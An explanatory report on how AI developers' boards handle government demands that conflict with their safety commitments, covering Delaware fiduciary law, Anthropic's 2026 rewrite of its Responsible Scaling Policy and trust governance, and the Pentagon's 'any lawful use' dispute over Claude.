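# When regulators' demands conflict with an AI developer's safety commitments, and how boards decide

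## What the demands are, and what the law allows a board to do

Companies that build advanced AI models publish safety commitments, which are promises about how they will handle those models. A developer may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, keep certain safeguards in place, forbid certain uses, or hold a model back until it meets stated conditions. Developers collect their commitments on the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, in a longer document, usually called a safety framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework. Both companies wrote their first versions voluntarily and have rewritten them since.

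Governments and outside advisers sometimes want things from AI companies that conflict with what the companies have promised. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to permit any lawful use of Claude, including uses the company had ruled out, and a government order took Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models, offline. Someone inside the company then has to choose between the demand and the company's own position, or find a way to avoid the choice. How much room they have depends mainly on the legal force of the demand and on company law, which for Anthropic and OpenAI means the law of Delaware, where both are incorporated.

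### Four kinds of demand, three directions

Demands on a developer differ first in what happens if the company says no.

- A binding order carries legal penalties. The company must obey it unless a court or the agency that issued it lifts it.
- A contract condition is a term that a government customer requires before it will buy, or keep buying. The company can refuse and lose the business.
- A request comes from officials and has no stated legal force, though there is often pressure behind it.
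- An advisory recommendation comes from an outside body, such as a panel of experts, and the company may reject it.

The distinctions between kinds of demand are less clear in practice. An agency that only makes a request may also have the power to investigate, and a customer that sets a condition may belong to the same government that regulates the company. So executives do better to work out what the sender could do next than to rely on what the demand is called.

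Demands also differ in what they require. Some require fewer safeguards, as when a customer wants the model to do something the developer has barred. The company can't agree without breaking its commitment. Others require more caution than the company thinks necessary, as when an agency wants a model held back although it passed the developer's own tests. Agreeing takes time and money but rarely breaks a promise, though the company gives up the final say over how dangerous its product is. A third kind requires proof that the company did what it promised, such as records, audits or access for outside testers. Even a company that kept its promises may find these demands awkward, because the proof can include information it has promised other people to keep private.

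### Who decides

Delaware law puts the board of directors in charge of a company's business and affairs. In practice, executives make almost all the decisions, and the board makes only the largest, such as approving a merger or choosing a chief executive. A letter from an agency therefore reaches management first. Unless executives are required or accustomed to passing such letters on, the directors may learn of one only after someone has answered it.

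A board can delegate part of its work to a committee, and in some companies another body has authority over the board or alongside it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its directors. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, and the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the safety of OpenAI's models. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, together hold a majority of its votes through a special class of shares. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds a majority of Meta's votes.

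In this report, "governing body" means the board and any trust, nonprofit parent or committee that shares its powers. An override occurs when a governing body uses its authority to reverse management, set aside outside advice or depart from a commitment. The power to choose directors is weaker than the power to answer a regulator directly. Trustees who dislike how the company responded to a ministry can usually do little except replace the people responsible, which takes too long when an order has a deadline of days.

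### Directors may not knowingly break the law

The firmest limit on a board is that its directors may not intentionally break the law. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors of the Walt Disney Company in a stockholder suit over the hiring and severance pay of Michael Ovitz, a former president of the company. The court gave as one example of bad faith a director who acts "with the intent to violate applicable positive law", meaning law actually in force. A company's charter may excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but it can't excuse bad faith, and the company may not reimburse them for it either.

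Nobody had accused the Disney directors of breaking a law, so the phrase was guidance for later cases. A much closer case, about safety, came five years later. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 people. The owner, Massey Energy, had already pleaded guilty to criminal charges over wilful breaches of mine safety law. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had publicly called it silly to think that government regulators knew more about mine safety than he did. Stockholders asked the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, to block the sale of the company, arguing among other things that the price ignored the value of their claims against the directors.

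The judge, Leo Strine, declined to block the sale in *Massey Energy Company* (2011), but he said the claims against the directors would probably survive a motion to dismiss. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. Directors may lobby to change a law they dislike, but until it changes they must try in good faith to have the company comply. Strine added that the stockholders might well fail at trial, since they would have to show what each director knew. The opinion was preliminary and did not find that anyone had breached a duty.

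The rule against knowingly breaking the law probably applies to an AI developer too, even if its motives are better than Massey's. Massey's managers believed that they understood safety better than their regulator, and an AI company might believe the same, possibly with better reason. The stockholders alleged that Massey put coal production ahead of miners' lives, whereas a developer that defied an order to remove a safeguard would be giving up money to protect the public. That difference does not seem to help under the Disney ruling, because the judges wrote about the intent to violate the law and made no exception for a good reason. Strine derived the rule from Delaware's chartering statute, which permits companies only lawful business by lawful acts. Neither case involved a board that broke the law to protect other people, so applying the rule to such a board is an inference, though a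 strong one.

Massey's independent directors also plainly overrode Blankenship. In November 2010, seven months after the explosion, they told him that they unanimously wanted him to stop publicly attacking the mine safety agency. They had the authority to do this all along. Blankenship left the next month.

Disputing an order is different from flouting it. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, was under a 2017 consent order (a settlement with the force of an order) from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which restricted how it marketed credit products. The bureau came to think that TransUnion was violating the order. According to the Court of Chancery's *TransUnion* opinion (2024), management kept a board committee informed while the company produced documents, answered warning letters and asked for meetings. In August 2021 the committee endorsed a revised compliance plan,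 in which the company defended its wording of one disputed disclosure, offered sworn testimony, and complained that it had spent four years asking for comments on its original plan and received none. The bureau still sued in 2022, and a federal judge let the suit go ahead.

TransUnion's stockholders then sued the directors for tolerating the violations, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the case. According to law firm Dechert's summary, *Delaware Court of Chancery Emphasizes the High Burden of Pleading Oversight Claim* (2024), the court treated steps toward compliance as evidence against bad faith even where they were "inadequate, delayed or misguided". The CFPB permanently dropped its own suit by agreement in February 2025, which left open whether TransUnion had broken the order. This is about the most useful precedent for a board that thinks a regulator is misreading the rules, because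 the directors were safe as a result of the company trying to comply while it argued.

### They must watch the critical risks

A board can also breach its duty by failing to monitor the company. The standard comes from the Court of Chancery's 1996 *Caremark* decision, about a health-care company that paid large fines after its sales staff bribed doctors to use its products. The directors had no part in the bribery, but the judge, William Allen, wrote that they still had a duty to try in good faith to ensure that the company had a system for reporting such information to them. Later judges have kept liability very hard to prove. A stockholder must show that the directors set up no reporting system at all, or that they had one and consciously ignored it.

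The case against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, shows what falls below even that standard. Three people died after eating the company's ice cream, which was contaminated with listeria. Records obtained by a stockholder suggested that no board committee dealt with food safety, that no procedure required managers to report on it, and that warnings which reached management never reached the directors. The directors answered that the company had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court held that nominal compliance with routine regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring a risk the court called "mission critical". It let the claim proceed to the evidence-gathering stage.

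A court would probably consider the dangers of a frontier AI model at least as central to its developer as listeria is to an ice cream company. If so, the developer's directors need some regular channel for safety information. The judges in *Marchand* left the design to the board, but listed arrangements that have usually satisfied courts, such as a committee responsible for safety, scheduled reports, and outside auditors or consultants.

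This duty mainly concerns compliance with law, which limits its power to make boards keep their promises. On Dechert's reading, the *TransUnion* opinion requires legal violations so obvious and serious that ignoring them amounts to bad faith, and ordinary business risk is not enough. A voluntary safety commitment isn't law. Quietly dropping a promised test may be reckless and may deceive customers, but by itself it doesn't fit a *Caremark* claim well unless a statute or order gives the promise legal force.

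### Otherwise the directors choose

Within these two limits, Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule. They presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, and they do not ask whether the decision was wise. A court will normally defer to the board whether it refuses a request or agrees to it.

Directors of an ordinary company may weigh other people's interests only so far as this serves the stockholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). If a government customer offers a large contract on the condition that the developer drop its ban on some use, the board can refuse, but its reason must ultimately be financial. For example, the board could reason that if the company accepted, it would lose the trust of other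 customers or its best engineers would leave.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, a form that Delaware created in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. A board with this duty may turn down a contract because it thinks the intended use would harm people, even if it expects stockholders to end up poorer.

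Few court decisions address the duty. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, another law firm's note, describes the form as now mainstream in AI and other industries, and the case law as scarce. The Court of Chancery first ruled on the duty in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*, a dispute unrelated to AI. MPower Financing was running short of cash and risked breaching its loan terms. A committee of independent directors accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that could raise their share of the company from about 25 to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued under the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, which requires directors who sell control of a company to seek the best price for stockholders.

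The court held that directors with a balancing duty can't owe a duty to pursue price alone. It dismissed the claims under a section of the statute that protects a director whose decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, Greco and Guarnera (2026) call this protection in effect a business judgment rule written into statute, and they advise directors to record in the minutes how they considered each of the three interests.

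The ruling is less useful on the balancing itself. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the stockholders mainly complained that the committee had not searched the market properly, and did not challenge its balancing as a whole. No judge has yet had to decide what counts as a bad balance.

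The statute protects a board that gives up a safety commitment just as well as one that keeps it, provided the directors informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. The public, for whose sake the company made the commitment, has no claim, because the Delaware Code states that directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. The extra freedom the statute gives directors matters most in a sale of the company, where *Revlon* would otherwise require them to seek the best price for stockholders. When a board responds to a government, that freedom probably affects the reasons directors can openly record more than the decisions they can defend, since directors could already justify a wide range of decisions by citing the company's long-term interests.

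A board probably cannot treat disobedience as one more thing to balance. The protective section contains no express exception for illegal acts, so a lawyer might argue that it protects an informed, disinterested decision to defy an order. That argument looks weak, because another section of the same subchapter keeps public benefit corporations under all of Delaware's general corporation law except where the subchapter adds or changes a requirement, and nothing in the subchapter changes the rule that companies may do only lawful business. *Drakes Landing* did not raise the point. Until a court addresses it, a sensible board will assume that the balancing duty applies only to choices among lawful options and that it must obey a valid order.

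### Six responses, and one set of user logs

A company that faces a demand it dislikes can comply, or comply under protest, disputing the basis of the demand in public or in court. It can offer a substitute that gives the other side most of what it wants. It can refuse and accept the consequences, or ask a court to narrow or strike down the demand. It can also amend its commitment to remove the conflict. A company can combine these responses, and TransUnion used several at once. Amending deserves some suspicion, because a promise that changes whenever someone applies pressure does little to bind the company, though sometimes the old wording was a mistake.

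In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised to delete users' conversations with its chatbot after thirty days. It also claims to catch most people who use the chatbot for fraud. An authority doubts this claim and demands a year of logs to check it. To prove the claim this way, the developer would have to break its promise to delete conversations.

Suppose a panel of experts set up by the regulator first advises the company to keep logs for a year. The advice isn't binding, so there is nothing to contest in court. Management can decline and explain why, and it can offer a substitute, such as monthly fraud statistics with names removed. If the company finds the advice persuasive, it can amend its promise, but in fairness to users it should probably tell them first and apply the change only to future conversations.

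Next the authority writes to the company and asks for the logs, citing no legal power. The company can still lawfully refuse, but the pressure is greater because the same officials may later decide something else it cares about. Companies are most likely to give way quietly at this stage, which is also when giving way is hardest to defend. Users whose conversations the company hands over could fairly accuse it of deceiving them, and it could not reply that the law left it no choice. The natural answer is to ask which power the authority is relying on, and meanwhile to offer the statistics, or an inspection by an independent auditor of whatever logs still exist. The company must not speed up its deletions to keep the logs from the authority, since US law makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation. The board should hear about the letter now if it has not already.

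The authority might instead be a customer that will renew a large contract only if the company keeps logs for a year. The decision is then commercial, and the directors should make it if the contract is big enough to matter. They might sell the authority a separate version of the chatbot with its own retention terms and keep the promise to everyone else. They might also refuse and lose the income. An ordinary board would justify refusing by the value of users' trust to the company, while the board of a public benefit corporation could cite the users' interests for their own sake. A lawsuit is unpromising if the customer is only choosing what to buy. It becomes more plausible if the government breaks its own purchasing rules or punishes the company beyond ending the contract.

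Finally, a court, or an agency acting under a statute, orders the company to preserve its logs from today and hand them over. The business judgment rule no longer protects a decision to refuse. The company can ask a judge to suspend the order or limit it to accounts under suspicion, and it can tell its users publicly that it thinks the order is wrong, unless the order forbids that. It has to stop deleting logs unless a judge suspends the order. Complying doesn't break the company's original promise if its lawyers included an exception for legal orders. Otherwise, the company will have to amend the promise and acknowledge the change. It can't hand over logs it has already deleted in the ordinary course, so the authority gets about thirty days of past conversations instead of a year.

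## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety commitment, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the duty to pause that had been in the policy since 2023. Because the commitment was voluntary, Delaware law left the decision to the directors. How much outsiders should trust such a commitment therefore depends on who must agree to change it.

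### From a duty to pause to a choice

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, was built on if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough, for example to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 required more protection than ASL-2 against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and planned to fill in the details later.

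The duty to pause followed from this design. When Anthropic announced the policy, it acknowledged that it would have to pause training of more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place fast enough. The duty had an exception, at least in later versions. Under version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable protections. If it did, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

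The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations to the industry. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April, after readers asked for clearer language, Anthropic (2026) added a sentence to the policy saying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. This did not restore the duty to pause, since any company is already free to do so.

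Anthropic replaced the old requirements with two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its goals for security, safeguards and other safety work. The goals are public and the company will grade itself on them, but they are not "hard commitments", according to Anthropic's post explaining the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). A Risk Report, due every three to six months, sets out what the models can do, how they might cause harm, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. It must also address any gap between Anthropic's own protections and those the company recommends to the industry.

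If a new model crossed a threshold while the matching safeguards needed another six months of work, the old policy would have required Anthropic to wait, find adequate interim protections, invoke the exception or amend the policy. If rivals are close behind, the new policy lets Anthropic continue and describe the gap in its next Risk Report.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's first reason was that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

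Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but it wrote that governments had come to put competitiveness and growth first and that federal discussion of safety had gained little traction. This matters because one company may be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone, which was Anthropic's third reason. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

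Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure and made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. This counts in its favour, since few outsiders would have noticed a weak definition of a level that did not yet exist.

However, Anthropic's account also contains the best evidence for the old approach. The company says the policy led it to build better classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, because it needed them to meet ASL-3. It hopes public goals will motivate its staff just as much. They might, but missing a goal is less serious for the company than being unable to release a model.

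On the day the rewrite took effect, the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over the permitted uses of Claude. Anthropic did not mention the Pentagon when it explained the rewrite, and its complaint about politics was that safety regulation was progressing slowly. The shared date is not evidence that one event caused the other.

### Who can change the policy

Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, could propose changes to it. The board approved changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no veto. Anthropic's change log records later powers for the trust, but no veto over amendments. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic did not disclose how the directors voted or what the trustees advised, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether anyone objected.

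The trust does have a say in some decisions under the new policy. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the ground that its model adds little to the danger already posed by other companies' models, the board and the trust must both approve, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. This requirement is a real check on the argument Anthropic is most likely to use when rivals are close.

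Version 3.2, from April 2026, expanded the trustees' role. They can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, they approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief them regularly. The February version had required outside review only in certain circumstances, and Anthropic said those circumstances did not apply to its models at the time, although it was running pilots. The reviewers must be experts without major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment of Anthropic's reasoning.

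All these powers come from the policy itself, so the board can take them away if it can still amend the policy after only consulting the trustees. The trust's power to choose directors is more secure because it comes with the trust's stock.

Anthropic records changes to the policy in a public log and, for most of the recent versions, publishes a marked-up comparison with the previous one. The log has no comparison for version 3.0, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite, so readers have to compare the two texts to find exactly what was removed. A California law requires large developers to justify material changes to their safety frameworks.

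Anthropic relies mostly on its own staff to find departures from the policy. In February 2026 it revised its internal rules for reporting non-compliance, adding reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. In October 2024 it had disclosed that it completed one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that it had replaced some specified tasks without updating the policy. Anthropic judged that these and one other lapse posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for the disclosure, but it was judging the seriousness of its own lapses.

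### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

A single share of Class T stock gives the trust the power to elect most of the board, and the directors it elects hold four of the seven seats. The share pays nothing and generally carries no vote on ordinary stockholder business. The trust can generally remove those directors too, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to work through the directors it elects.

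In early October 2026, directors elected by the trust held only half of the filled board seats, because the trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Its three directors were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom outside investors had elected. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. With the support of the other two, Dario Amodei could therefore have passed an amendment that all three trust-elected directors opposed.

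The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. Loops presumes that this notice is meant to let the trust stop a transaction it dislikes by acting through its directors. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The trust's Class T vote doesn't explain this power, so it would have to come from other documents.

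Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust is meant to have five members, and in late October it had four, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July
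- Christopher Stubbs, the Harvard astrophysicist, whose appointment Anthropic announced on 21 October

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, held the fifth seat until August, when he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing in Kahn's report suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. But the trust's authority depends on its members having no financial interest in the company, and a trustee who might later want a senior post there has a reason to stay on good terms with management. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two after leaving the trust before joining the company would reduce this problem.

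### What the share listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Public investors bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. They have little say because seven of the company's founders hold, through Founder LLC, a Class F share that always carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general stockholder matters. Any four of the seven can direct that vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

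Stockholders do not vote on the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the founders' share gives them no direct power to amend it. Their share does let them choose the three directors whom the trust does not elect, including the one who holds the seat that outside investors used to fill. An investor can't force Anthropic to drop or keep a costly safeguard by buying shares.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. According to loops, the company's charter contained no such override before the listing, and loops inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. Non-founder employees vote on certain special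 matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

If thezvi is right, the people who can overrule the trustees have far more money at stake than the trustees do. The revised prospectus lists more than 240 million shares for each of the seven founders, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, worth about $20 billion per founder at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, so their personal interest is smaller than their holdings. They might also overrule the trust for good reasons, such as negligence by the trustees. But the trust is a weaker check on the founders than its four board seats suggest, particularly when founders and staff agree.

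The listing also exempted Anthropic from needing an independent committee to nominate directors, because Nasdaq treats it as a controlled company when the trust elects most of the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, says that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Liddell. Once most of the founders have gone, their special share and the employees' Class E shares will expire. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on.

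### How much an amendable promise binds

Anthropic's record gives some support to the suspicion that a promise a company can amend binds it very little. The company published eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and some of the changes look convenient. After finishing tests three days late in 2024, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In version 3.0, it then removed the duty to pause, before it had reached the levels at which it said the requirements might be impossible to meet alone.

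Anthropic's defence is that a rigid promise would have failed in a worse way. If no single company can meet a standard, a strict duty to meet it would force a company to stop competing while less careful developers continued. Few boards would accept that. They would more likely reinterpret or ignore the standard, and the public might not find out. When a company amends its policy openly, people at least know what it has committed to. Anthropic has also used amendments to tighten the policy, as when it added thresholds in March 2025 and gave the trust new powers in April 2026.

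This defence is persuasive about the need for a way to change the policy, but less so about leaving the final decision to the company's own board. Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and let the trust waive it, with published reasons, if the safeguards proved impossible or a reckless rival was ahead. It could also have required ninety days between publishing a weaker commitment and relying on it, to give trustees, employees and officials time to object. Either rule would have let the company adapt while making it harder to drop a promise under pressure.

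Trustees might grant every waiver requested. Thezvi describes the trust as a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its members would depend heavily on management for technical advice. But they own no shares that a pause would devalue, so their agreement would be better evidence that the change was necessary than the board's approval alone.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." His promise sounds close to the old duty to pause. Thezvi had earlier read the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The current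 policy lets the company either wait or proceed when a model is ready before its safeguards are.

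## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use of Claude

On 24 February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over its usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with Claude and is separate from the scaling policy that took effect the same day. The version for the US military ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The Pentagon wanted both limits removed. Anthropic refused, and the government then tried to cut it off from all federal work and from every company that supplies the military.

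### A contract with two exclusions

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security users and supplied through other contractors. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Another part of the department cleared the company for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

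The usage policy for the military was looser than the public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The two exclusions had been there from the start, but only as contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy, so it relied on the military to comply.

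In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. As a condition of the contract, the Pentagon required Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Making an exception for Anthropic would then have meant publicly retreating from his own policy.

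Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email from December with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued mainly from Claude's capabilities, saying it was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic was also concerned that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

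### The ultimatum and the last offers

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until about five o'clock on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

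If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which allows the government to exclude a supplier's product from certain federal systems on security grounds. He would also stop other agencies, and anyone affiliated with the department, from working with Anthropic. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence, and compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

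Anthropic's directors could lawfully refuse the contract condition and risk the designation, but an order under the Defense Production Act would have been binding. The two threats were also inconsistent, because the designation implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while an order under the act implied that it was essential to it. The Pentagon later dropped the threat to use the act, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times and the Atlantic.

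Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

The talks went on regardless, and on Friday morning Anthropic learned that Hegseth's team would make a significant concession. It would remove phrases such as "as appropriate" from the Pentagon's promises, which officials could have used to reinterpret those promises later. By the afternoon the dispute had narrowed to bulk data about Americans. Michael wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including people's locations and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence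 Surveillance Act in return for a legally binding guarantee that commercial data on Americans would be off limits, but the Pentagon refused.

One proposal on autonomous weapons was to keep Claude in cloud data centres and out of the weapons. Anthropic rejected this because drones can connect to a data centre over a network, so a model in Virginia could still be making decisions on a battlefield. It offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable.

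At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some other agencies to phase it out. He had told Hegseth that morning that the post was ready, so Anthropic's last offer may have had little chance. At 5:14 Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

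Hegseth signed the formal findings on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues that Congress and the courts set the legal limits on military action, and that the department is responsible for observing them. An unelected supplier that adds its own limits would then be deciding what the military may do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that backed the Pentagon in court, made a milder argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a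 supplier the military relies on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

Michael gave the court two examples of this uncertainty. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its exclusions. The second example was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a conversation with another contractor. Lin gave the second example little weight because Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. The first is more troubling because, if Michael's account is right, an officer with minutes to act might have had to wait for Anthropic to respond.

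The Pentagon also worried about its contractors. On CNBC in November, the day after Anthropic's share listing, Michael asked "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms kept Claude out of weapons development and battlefield management. This complaint went beyond the two exclusions at issue in February.

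Anthropic answered that legality is too weak a standard when the law has fallen behind the technology. A government may break no law by obtaining someone's location history, searches or card payments. With a capable model, it could combine those records for millions of people, which earlier governments lacked the analysts to do. The Pentagon's promise to stay within the law would not have prevented this, because the Pentagon presumably considered the use lawful when it asked for it. The company objected to autonomous weapons because of their current reliability, and held that they might one day be more precise than human operators.

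Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, is sceptical of everyone involved. She points out that a Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's demands largely matched existing rules. She thinks the Pentagon forced the confrontation partly to avoid setting a precedent for later negotiations. She also finds Amodei's stance less principled than it looks, because his statement did not rule out fully autonomous weapons once the technology improves.

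I think the Pentagon was plainly entitled to buy from someone else, and Anthropic never disputed this. But most of the Pentagon's reasons justify only a change of supplier. If it feared an interruption in the middle of an operation, it could stop using Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. That fear doesn't justify making a company that produces tyres for army trucks cancel its Claude subscription.

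### Who decided at Anthropic

Amodei spoke for Anthropic at every stage that Lin described. He wrote the emails, led the company's side at the meeting and signed the refusal. Minutes before the deadline, Michael demanded to speak to Amodei and was told he was in a meeting with his leadership team and needed more time.

Judge Lin's account mentions neither a decision by Anthropic's board nor advice from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and The Decoder's account names only executives on Anthropic's side. These omissions are weak evidence about what the directors did. Lin had to decide whether the government had acted lawfully, which did not depend on who at Anthropic had approved the refusal. Amodei is also a director, so at least one board member knew about the dispute.

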